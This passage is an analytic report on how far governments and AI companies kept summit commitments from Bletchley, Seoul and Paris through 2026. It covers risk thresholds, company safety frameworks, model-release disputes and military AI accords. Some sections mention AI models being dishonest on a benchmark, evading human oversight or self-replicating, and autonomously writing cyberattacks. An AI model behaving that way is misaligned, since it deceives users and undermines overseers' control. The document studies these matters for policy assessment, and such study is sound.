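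A more generous explanation is that Bletchley influenced companies without binding them. The summit created an expectation that governments would test models before release, MPs and journalists complained when companies fell short of it, and the companies moved closer to meeting it. The timing fits, since the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 came within a year of the Politico report. But the American agreements of August 2024 came in between, and companies had other reasons to want a good relationship with Washington, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to Bletchley.

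Under either explanation, Britain has nothing to rely on when a company's own government objects. Anthropic had to weigh a useful relationship with a foreign tester against a request from the White House, which earlier in the year had stopped it from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Britain could not point to a clause that either company had broken. It also could not accuse the American government of breaking the Bletchley statement, because the statement is consistent with testing at home first, at least if the home government later shares its results.

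If Parliament had required models to be tested before release in Britain, an American company under the same White House request would have had to delay its British launch or ask Washington for an exception. That would have given Washington a commercial reason to settle the matter quickly. It would not have fully solved the problem, however, and British users might have waited longer for new models.

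The companies have partly kept the promise as ministers described it. Google DeepMind gave early access from the start. OpenAI and Anthropic started late but then went further than anyone had asked, and an outside government interrupted this access in 2026. There is little public evidence either way about the other companies present. Ministers told Parliament that the companies had made commitments, and it seems fairer to hold the companies to that account than to excuse them because nobody published the terms. A stricter assessment could rely on the written statement alone, which contains no company promise to assess.

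## Shared risk thresholds promised in Seoul

On 22 May 2024, the second day of the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Two paragraphs near its end, W2 and W3, are unusually easy to compare because the same governments agreed to both, with the same deadline, the French summit of February 2025. W2 concerns the final version of the scientific report, and W3 concerns the thresholds at which frontier AI would pose severe risks. The report came out on time, but the thresholds never appeared.

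| | W2: the scientific report | W3: the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| What ministers wrote | They "look forward to the final publication" | They "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia |
| What was due | A finished report | "proposals for consideration" |
| Deadline | Before the French summit | Before the French summit |
| Who would do the work | Yoshua Bengio's team, with a British secretariat | Nobody in particular |
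| Progress by May 2024 | Interim version published | Some dangerous capabilities described, no levels set |
| Result by the deadline | Published on 29 January 2025 | No public proposal |

The report was already well under way, which mattered more than the hedges in W3. The ministers only had to let Bengio's team finish it, whereas somebody had to start work on the thresholds. The hedges, a "plan" and an "ambition", explain little because W2 is hardly firmer. To "look forward to" a report commits a minister to nothing, and the stronger verb in that paragraph, "resolve", applies only to later reports.

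W3 also covers both limits on risk and limits on capability, which Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A limit on risk sets how much risk is too much, for example that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. A limit on capability sets what a model must not be able to do, either at all or without extra safeguards.

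Earlier in the statement, the ministers had begun to identify dangerous capabilities. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in making or using chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by replicating itself without permission. But they set no threshold, because they did not say how much assistance counts as meaningful.

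### How ministers presented it

The British government, which co-hosted the summit, described the commitment in firmer terms than the agreed text. Its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, said countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds" for frontier AI. The next paragraph of the release is closer to the agreed text and mentions the "ambition of developing proposals". Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, did not mention this ambition when she promised that governments would work together to "set thresholds where risks become severe".

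The stronger version spread to the press and Parliament. The headline of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described the 27 nations and the EU as setting "red lines". The next day, in the debate recorded in the House of Commons' *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), junior minister Saqib Bhatti told MPs that countries had "agreed to set thresholds". Chris Bryant, speaking for the opposition, asked how governments would draw up the thresholds and what legal force they would have in Britain. Bhatti confirmed that the summit's agreements were voluntary but did not explain how the thresholds would be drawn up. He may not have had an answer, because the ministers at the summit had not assigned anyone to draft them.

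### What governments did before Paris

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, opened a consultation on the subject in late July 2024. *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* cited Seoul among its reasons and asked six questions, including whether limits based on computing power were appropriate and what should be required of systems that exceed a limit. The consultation drew 45 participants, even after the OECD extended the deadline by three weeks.

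*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) invited 379 experts and got answers from 166, who rated their agreement with 98 statements. Most agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that governments should be able to enforce them. Most also agreed that companies should disclose when they exceed a threshold. Respondents were divided on how to set any particular threshold, how many tiers there should be, and what a company should do after a breach besides reporting it.

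The experts largely agreed on what a good threshold would be like, but did not agree on a specific one. The survey was not designed to produce a number. It also did not directly ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this may have nudged participants towards favouring them. Their paper came out in August 2025, six months after the deadline in W3.

An OECD expert group took up both the scientific report and the thresholds when it met on 14 November 2024. According to the OECD's summary (2025), Bengio and a colleague presented a draft of the scientific report, which had just been through a round of comments and was due in three months. The survey team then presented its preliminary results. Some participants questioned whether thresholds were the right tool. They suggested that a speed limit makes sense because danger rises substantially above a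 certain speed, but that AI risks may not always behave like that. Others pointed out that scientists can try to measure a risk, but how much of it to tolerate is a question of values.

Britain's follow-up to Seoul focused on companies. The UK government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* (2024) announced a conference in San Francisco that November to help companies prepare the safety frameworks they had promised, but did not mention the governments' promise. The AI Security Institute's call for submissions, *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024), included the question "Who should set thresholds and why?", but as one item in a long list about company frameworks.

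By January 2025 even specialists seem to have stopped expecting progress on the shared thresholds. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, named three core initiatives on which governments should report progress in Paris: the company frameworks, the scientific report and the network of safety institutes. It did not include the thresholds. Ignorance is unlikely to explain the omission, because one of the writers, Markus Anderljung, had co-written the paper on risk thresholds, and another, Robert Trager, had worked on the OECD survey.

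The OECD and the British institute organised the last event before the summit, a two-hour session at a university outside Paris on 7 February. The programme, in the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), lists speakers from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the nuclear and aviation fields, but no ministers. It still describes the Seoul promise as an "ambition to identify thresholds". An account published afterwards, the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, says the discussions in Paris "started this urgent process". It ends with open questions, such as what should happen when a model crosses a threshold, and invites people working on them to email the British technology department.

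Officials and experts did collaborate with companies and academics, as set out in W3, but they did not produce the proposals. Governments may have exchanged drafts in private, but no proposal is public, and the organisers would probably not have described the process as just starting if one had already been put forward.

### The Paris statement

The AI Action Summit (2025) statement, issued on 11 February, does not mention thresholds. Its signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits but only "note the voluntary commitments launched there", a minimal acknowledgment in a diplomatic text. The only risks they commit to keep addressing are those to "information integrity". The statement's new initiatives are mostly deliverables: a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories on jobs.

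Of the 27 countries that had agreed to the Seoul statement, 21 signed the one in Paris. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States did not. China, which had not agreed to the Seoul statement, signed the Paris one.

Britain said that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". It did not complain publicly about the missing thresholds, although it had done more than any other government to publicize them. The American reasons are less clear. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI researcher at Cambridge, reports wide speculation that the statement's language on diversity and inclusion was part of the problem. Vice President JD Vance told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety."

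Neither refusal can have removed the thresholds, because they were already missing from the draft. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* found the final statement identical to a version the newsletter had leaked the week before. EU governments had approved the EU's endorsement by 6 February, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025). American pressure could still have shaped earlier drafts. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a Times report that Washington had stipulated that the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. Thresholds were not among the reported conditions. The published text mentions the UN and the environment, so either France did not accept all of the conditions or the report was wrong.

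Transformer wrote that Paris "ignored" the Seoul promises entirely. That is accurate for the statement but a little unfair to the summit, since the session on 7 February was an official side event. An article carried by eTrade for all called the summit a success because it moved the debate from AI risk to innovation and the public good. On that view, governments were right to drop the thresholds. However, they never announced that they had dropped them or explained why.

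### New Delhi

A year later, governments had moved even further from the subject. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, compared the New Delhi Declaration with the Bletchley one and found that the newer text never uses the words "risk" or "safety". It comes closest when it acknowledges that "potential security aspects remain important", and then lists voluntary measures, technical tools and shared guidance. The declaration also describes "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" as "foundational to building trust" (quoted in TRT World, *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration*, 2026), but it presents security there as a way to get more benefit from AI, not as a reason to limit it.

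In New Delhi, companies separately promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in under-represented languages (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Both promises are useful, but neither restricts what a company may build. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that delegates had discussed risks, including loss of control, "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome did not include them.

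The promise in W3 has lapsed. Governments missed the deadline, and neither of the next two summit declarations renewed the commitment. The November 2026 accord contains no shared limits either.

### Why nobody wrote the thresholds

Setting shared risk thresholds seemed easier than producing the scientific report. The thresholds could fit on two pages, while the report took a large team more than a year. Writing them would not have required anyone to inspect a company or test a model. If governments kept the promises that took little work to carry out, they should have kept this one.

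One explanation is that France had other priorities. It widened the agenda to five tracks and put safety inside the one on trust. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, sessions on security threats and company frameworks took place in hotels around the city, and the scientific report was discussed in a back room. The organisers' own consultation of over 11,000 citizens and 200 expert organisations had identified thresholds as a key concern, according to Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank. But the change of host cannot be the full explanation, because the scientific report survived under the same host, and by September 2024 Britain, which had promoted the thresholds, was already concentrating on the companies' frameworks instead.

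The report survived partly because it had its own chair, secretariat and publication date, so France, as host, would have had to intervene to stop it. Nobody was responsible for drafting the thresholds. The OECD chose to study them, but ministers had not asked it for a proposal, and the summits have no permanent staff who might have noticed that one was due. In a January 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues suggested that ministers and technical experts meet between summits, partly to track progress on earlier promises. Such a meeting in autumn 2024 would at least have forced someone to report that there was no draft.

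This explanation best fits the contrast between W2 and W3, but it is incomplete. The network of safety institutes also had no owner at first. The American government then took it on, and someone could have done the same for the thresholds.

Perhaps nobody set the thresholds because the science was not ready. Jack Clark of Anthropic said in Seoul that he had asked everyone he met what safety meant to them and got "a different answer from each person", according to The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024). The scientific report listed "sensible risk thresholds" among the questions on which more research would help, according to a summary by the law firm Wiggin. Aviation regulators can require that a catastrophic failure happen no more than once in a billion flight hours because they have long records of flights and failures. Frontier AI has little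 past data, and a general-purpose model can cause harm in too many ways to list.

All of this makes a good threshold hard to write, but W3 only called for proposals to consider. Some participants in the February session pointed out that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss its thresholds. Governments had already chosen numbers for AI. The EU's AI Act placed extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and President Biden's executive order used 10²⁶. These numbers are crude proxies for risk, and they trigger reporting and oversight rather than a ban, but they show that governments can act before the science is settled. Companies were also writing their own thresholds. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* urged the Paris summit to adopt "reasonable, even if imperfect" interim thresholds and update them as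 knowledge improved.

The remaining explanation is the fear that an agreed number would later become binding. Regulators, courts and opposition politicians could have quoted a shared threshold even though it was not law. Within months of the unpublished understanding on model testing, British MPs were treating it as an agreement that companies could breach. A published limit with 28 signatories would have been much easier to use in this way, and the experts in the OECD survey wanted thresholds that governments could enforce. The United States had the most to lose, because most of the leading developers were American. Its position was explicit by the time of the New Delhi summit, where Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected centralised oversight of AI.

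The evidence for this fear is only circumstantial. No government is known to have opposed the thresholds on these grounds, and there was no public draft to oppose. But the fear would explain why the effort needed to write a document was a poor guide to what governments would do. Experts could write the scientific report as long as governments tolerated it, whereas shared thresholds required governments to agree. Even for the mild Paris statement, the EU had to put a formal vote to its member states and extend the procedure twice. An official who volunteered to draft the thresholds would have had to negotiate that agreement, probably with a dispute over the numbers.

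The most likely explanation is that nobody had to draft the thresholds or wanted to, and that France then had no reason to revive the idea. Fear of being bound probably contributed to the reluctance, but it is harder to judge how much because ministers never asked a named body, such as the network of safety institutes, to write a proposal that they would have had to accept, amend or reject.

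## Company safety frameworks and the promise not to deploy

Ministers did not write their shared thresholds, but the companies at Seoul had promised to write their own by the same deadline. The Seoul Commitments contain four promises that should be assessed separately. The numbers below cover only the sixteen original signatories.

| What the companies promised | Kind of promise | Who did it | Grade |
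|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | Deliverable promise | 10 of 16, one of them at first only in draft | Partly kept |
| Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable | Deliverable promise, though it prepares a constraint | 8 of 16 | Partly kept |
| Explain how they chose the thresholds, with examples | Deliverable promise | Some gave examples, but none documented how it decided how much risk to accept | Partly kept, but only just |
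| Not develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds | Behavioral constraint | 6 of 16 wrote conditions for halting both into their frameworks | Partly kept, and weakening |

### Who published a framework

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps the most careful count of published frameworks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had one as of that December. Ten are original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two, Nvidia and the coding start-up Magic, joined just before the Paris summit, along with the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 7 February 2025). So ten of the sixteen original signatories published a framework, as did two of the four later ones. The figure "12 of 16", which sometimes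 appears, probably comes from comparing all twelve publishers with only the original signatories.

According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, four of the remaining original signatories had published nothing: Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither among the twelve. Its inclusion of Cohere is generous, because the companies had promised a framework "focused on severe risks" and Cohere's deals mainly with harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

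The count did not grow during 2025. METR (2025) had already listed the same twelve companies in March, with xAI's framework marked as a draft. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found no published framework from Mistral or from Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai. Mistral may have an unpublished one, because it has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires companies to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. The index covers only nine companies, so it could have missed a framework that one of the smaller signatories published after METR's count.

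The accord probably did cause some companies to publish. METR compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in August 2024, and twelve companies' policies the following March. Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*, which preserves a copy of METR's list, dates Meta's framework to 3 February 2025 and Microsoft's to 8 February, two days before the Paris summit opened. Both companies are unlikely to have chosen that week by chance. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published their first versions in 2023, before anyone asked them to at the Seoul summit, and Google published its first version in the month of that summit.

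### How specific the thresholds are

METR finds capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. Among the original signatories that published, only Cohere and Naver lack them.

Some of the thresholds are fairly precise. OpenAI would treat a model as dangerously good at improving AI if it helped produce a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and kept this up for several months. Someone with access to the company's records could check whether this had happened. xAI set a limit for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from attacks with weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. But neither xAI's limit nor OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a probability, so it is unclear how likely such a disaster would have to be before either company considered the risk intolerable.

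Most frameworks are vaguer. Several refer to "meaningful uplift", or significant help to someone trying to cause harm, without specifying how much help counts. The ministers' statement at Seoul did not specify this either.

The most detailed critique comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. A company could have scored 54% by copying the best existing practice on every criterion.

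These criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed their risks for decades. A framework could therefore satisfy the Seoul Commitments and still score badly. Some of the criteria overlap with what the companies had signed, though, and the results on those are more telling:

- Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantitative thresholds. The Seoul Commitments do not require numbers, but they do include the line "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."
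- No company documented a process for deciding how much risk it would tolerate. The signatories had promised an explanation of how they decided on their thresholds.
- Almost every company scored zero for seeking outside guidance on its risk tolerance. Under the Commitments, companies should define thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate.

The companies did explain some of their reasoning. Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets the threshold at the smallest set of capabilities the model would need to do so. Meta describes scenarios, such as a fully automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network. These are the kind of examples the companies had promised. But they did not judge how large a chance of such an event is too large, and it is hard to call a risk intolerable without that judgement.

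The companies had also agreed that their thresholds should align with relevant international agreements. But governments never produced shared thresholds, so the companies had little to align with, and each chose its own.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded the sixteen original signatories shortly after the deadline. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise, including Meta and xAI, which had published something, and Mistral, which had not. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. (METR's separate count of ten covers the original signatories that published a framework.) The grades are one organisation's judgement, but SaferAI used a different method and also found the thresholds vague.

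### What would make a company stop

METR finds that nine of the ten original signatories' frameworks, all but Cohere's, include conditions for halting deployment, and six include conditions for halting development. The table gives the main provisions of eight companies' frameworks as of December 2025. Naver's framework also had a deployment condition, but a very general one.

| Company | What it would do | What left it room |
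|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Pause development and deployment over a risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate" | Microsoft decides what is sufficient |
| G42 | Restrict deployment if safeguards fall short, and pause development if security does | A restricted deployment is still a deployment |
| Meta | Stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | A model that only matched a rival's might not count |
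| OpenAI | Halt development at its highest capability level until it has specified adequate safeguards | The chief executive can accept any remaining risk |
| Anthropic | Pause training until security meets the required standard, and withdraw a released model as a last resort | It could use interim measures, or lower its standard if a less careful rival had similar capabilities |
| Google DeepMind | Go ahead once it judges that safeguards have brought the risk to an "appropriate level" | Its security could be adequate if it matched that of similar models |
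| Amazon | Not deploy a model above a threshold without appropriate safeguards | No condition for halting development |
| xAI | Not deploy a model that answers 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries, or is dishonest at least half the time on a standard test | No condition for halting development |

METR counted clauses, some of which would be hard to enforce. Microsoft's wording is the strongest, but Stelling and colleagues gave the company no more than 25% for its policy on halting. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored highest, with 50% each.

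The provisions that refer to competitors are a particular problem because they depart from the promise the companies signed at Seoul, which made no exception for what their rivals were doing. These provisions are defensible, since a company that holds back adds little safety when an equally dangerous model is already available. But if each company measures its risk against what its rivals have already released, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them.

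Under the Seoul Commitments, companies' "approaches" to meeting the commitments "may evolve in the future", provided that they publish their reasons. This permission also covers the paragraph containing the promise not to deploy, so a company could argue that it may soften its halting conditions and still comply. It is more natural to read the permission as covering methods and not the promise, which would otherwise mean very little, but the wording allows either reading. By mid-2026 four companies had made some use of this freedom. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

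### When the rules met a product

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several disputes, tracked by the Midas Project, over companies releasing models past their own limits. The clearest case involves xAI. Its February 2025 draft framework was mostly placeholders, and the company published a fuller version that August, six months late. The new version set a limit of 50% for dishonesty on a benchmark called MASK. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%.

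xAI's answer was that the model was for coding, so the limit did not apply. As Gallagher points out, a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it carries out tasks by itself, as coding agents do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49%. Perhaps xAI trained it to meet the limit, which would mean that the framework had a small effect on conduct. It could also have landed there by chance.

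In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as "High" capability in cybersecurity. On Gallagher's reading of OpenAI's framework, that classification should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. It also said that it had no robust way to measure this ability, which under its interpretation helps determine whether the safeguards apply.

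Google's case concerns evaluation rather than a threshold. Its framework provides for a new risk assessment when a model gains "meaningful new capabilities". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson first said the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later said Google had done additional ones. A week after the release, Google published Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the public had been using an unannounced new model during that week, which is plausible but not certain.

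None of the three cases proves that a company broke the final Seoul promise, which applies only "in the extreme", when no safeguard can bring the risk below the threshold. Most signatories may never have had a model in that position. xAI came closest to breaking the promise, because it set a numerical limit and released a model that exceeded it. It could still have argued that a dishonest coding assistant was not an intolerable risk, although its own framework had made meeting the limit a condition of deployment.

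Many frameworks were also still incomplete in practice. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index lists Anthropic and Meta as having substantially implemented theirs, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs two years after signing. Anthropic's rating is based on its own survey answers.

### Two cases of restraint at Anthropic

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards known as ASL-3, which were stronger than any it had used before. Its policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards. They included the classifiers that the British and American institutes later tried to defeat.

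The protections Anthropic added are good evidence that a written threshold can change a company's conduct, since it might otherwise have postponed them. They are much weaker evidence that the Seoul accord had an effect, because Anthropic had adopted its policy in September 2023, eight months earlier. The threshold also required only extra engineering work, and Anthropic still released the model.

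The restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 cost Anthropic more. The company gave its best model only to selected organisations, which meant giving up sales to the general public, at least for a while. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and web browser. It could also write working attacks without human guidance, in some runs for less than $50. Restricting its release is about as close as any signatory came in this period to doing what the final Seoul promise describes.

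But the promise was probably not why Anthropic held back Mythos. Two months earlier, the company had dropped its own commitment to pause if it could not meet its safety thresholds. It also had other reasons to withhold the model. Criminals could have used it against Anthropic's customers, the company could have faced lawsuits, and software makers needed time to fix the flaws. The government might well have intervened too. In June, the White House forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with more safeguards.

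The Seoul Commitments may also have influenced companies indirectly. By 2026 the large companies employed staff to test for dangerous capabilities and routinely asked whether a model was safe to release, and the commitments probably helped spread both practices. This argument is stronger for companies that wrote their first framework after Seoul than for Anthropic. There is no well-known case of Amazon, Meta or Microsoft holding back a model and citing its new framework as the reason, which would be the best evidence of such influence.

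The simplest explanation for Mythos is that the danger was so obvious and immediate that restraint suited the company. Neither Anthropic case tests a promise not to deploy in the situation where it matters most, when the danger is less obvious and a rival is about to release something similar.

### The White House commitments, point by point

The White House commitments of 2023 allow a finer comparison, because Wang and colleagues scored each one separately. Two researchers independently judged all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the team settled the rest by discussion. These are the average scores for the sixteen companies:

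| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Testing models by attacking them | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The study gives two average scores for model weights, 17% and 23%, because it scores Palantir inconsistently. The text lists Palantir among the eleven companies that scored zero, which produces the 17% average, while the detailed table gives it full marks, which produces 23%. Either average is the lowest of the eight.

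The score for labelling overstates what the companies did, because half of them did not make audio or image models and so met most of the requirements without doing anything. Still, the eight that did make them averaged 84%, which is higher than the score for any other commitment. This counts somewhat against the idea that companies keep only promises to publish and convene, since labelling involves changing a product. But the change was fairly easy, because an industry standard already existed and six of the eight companies helped run the body behind it.

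The information-sharing scores fit the general pattern much better. All sixteen companies got credit for joining a forum, because all had joined a consortium run by the American safety institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through their agreements to let the institute test their models. The average score of 53% doesn't show this difference between joining a forum and sharing non-public information.

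The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than fifteen months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better. If so, the commitments were partly shallow. Wang and colleagues cannot confirm this because they did not measure what the companies were doing before they signed.

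It also covered only what companies had disclosed, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, they had not promised to disclose how they were complying. Secrecy may therefore explain part of the low score for model weights. It is a weaker explanation for the low score on rewards for reporting flaws, because a reward scheme hardly works unless people know about it.

### The Hiroshima code and its reports

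The G7 governments promised in the Hiroshima code to develop proposals for monitoring tools, and they followed through in February 2025 with a reporting scheme hosted by the OECD. Companies answer a questionnaire on seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filed substantive reports. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, although all three are based in G7 countries. The index's three Chinese companies had not either, but China is not a G7 member.

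Participation is voluntary and companies describe their own practices, so it is mostly up to outside readers to notice a thin or misleading answer. The Future of Life Institute argues that publication at least puts a company's reputation at stake and lets others compare its practices with those of its rivals. These benefits apply only to companies that file, and critics have less information about a company that stays out. The scheme was updated in May 2026, around the time of a meeting of G7 digital ministers. Tanner and colleagues note that the texts G7 leaders adopted a month later at their summit in Évian did not mention the Hiroshima process.

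## Military AI and the talks between the United States and China

Most of the promises so far would have restricted companies, whereas accords on military AI would restrict the governments that sign them, as would a deal between the United States and China on how to develop the technology. These texts have mostly produced meetings and principles, and their few restrictions require the leading signatories to give up little.

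| Text | Conduct it restricts | Already practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | How armed forces review, test and supervise AI systems | Yes in the United States, less clear elsewhere |
| Texts of the REAIM summits (2023, 2024, 2026) | Much the same, in general terms | Largely, for countries that already had a policy on military AI |
| Biden–Xi statement (2024) | Letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons | Yes, as far as anyone outside knows |
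| Geneva decision on autonomous weapons (2026) | Nothing yet | Does not apply |
| Trump–Xi agreements on AI (2026) | Nothing yet | Does not apply |

### The American declaration

The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. By the end of 2024, 58 countries had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. The declaration does not ban any weapon, but under its ten measures armed forces should carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train the people who operate AI systems, test the systems throughout their working lives, and be able to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways.

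Nearly all of this was already American policy, so the United States was in effect inviting other countries to adopt its own rules. The Pentagon had adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and parts of the Declaration follow them almost word for word. Both include the phrase "explicit, well-defined uses" and call for the ability to deactivate a misbehaving system. A Pentagon directive from 2012 required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

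Meeting these commitments could still have required real work from a country with no policy of its own. It is hard to know how many governments did that work, because they promised to publish only the information they thought appropriate. The endorsing countries did hold a first plenary in March 2024 and set up working groups.

The November revision also dropped the February version's only sentence about nuclear weapons, which had called for human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use them. This was also American policy, set out in the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review, so American reluctance to accept new limits is unlikely to explain the removal.

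### Three summits with shrinking support

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Support for the outcome fell sharply at the third summit.

| Summit | Outcome | Countries endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | A call to action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | A "blueprint for action" | About 60 | Yes | No |
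| A Coruña, February 2026 | Twenty principles | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

The great powers may have left as the texts became more specific. The Hague text did little more than call for the responsible use of military AI. The Seoul text restored the sentence on nuclear weapons that the United States had dropped from its own declaration. The A Coruña principles covered chains of command, risk assessment, testing, and, where national security allowed, sharing information about national oversight.

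The A Coruña principles were still undemanding, and the American armed forces could probably have met most of them without changing anything. Easy terms are therefore not enough to make a government sign. The American administration had changed since Seoul, and delegates told Reuters that strained relations between Washington and Europe had made some countries hesitant. Later that month the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which commits its signatories to even less.

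Neither the United States nor China broke a promise by not endorsing the A Coruña text. The organisers held the summits they had promised, and an expert commission that the Dutch government had announced in The Hague published its report in September 2025.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not sign a document, and the commitment is a sentence in the two governments' accounts of the meeting.

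The agreement does restrict conduct, since neither country may let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, but neither was known to want to. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022. China had not made it publicly, but its leaders keep tight central control of the arsenal, and a system that could launch by itself would have taken some of that control from them.

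The Lima statement is also narrower than the Seoul blueprint, which China had declined to endorse two months earlier. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the blueprint covers actions that inform that decision. Under the Lima wording, an AI system could still analyse satellite data, warn of incoming missiles and recommend a response to a president with a few minutes to choose. Armed forces have practical reasons to want these uses, so limiting them would be a bigger concession. It is unclear whether this difference explains why China accepted one text and not the other.

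A promise that is easy to make can still be useful. If AI improves and warning times shrink, a government may become more tempted to automate its response, but it would have to break its promise to do so. The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons is a precedent, because governments agreed to it before armies had fielded such weapons widely. As far as is publicly known, both countries have kept the Lima promise.

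### Autonomous weapons at Geneva

Delay makes a restriction harder to accept, as the talks on lethal autonomous weapons show. These weapons can find and attack targets with little or no human involvement. Members of a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed in 2013 to discuss them. Since then, drones with some ability to guide themselves have become ordinary equipment in the war in Ukraine.

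In early September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story, describes the text as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. A five-day conference in November ran through its last night. On 21 November the chair, Julien Thöni, announced that the 128 participating countries would start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

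The participants did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding. They had also left this open in 2023, when they told their experts to work out the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". After thirteen years, they had a definition and a schedule but no agreed limit.

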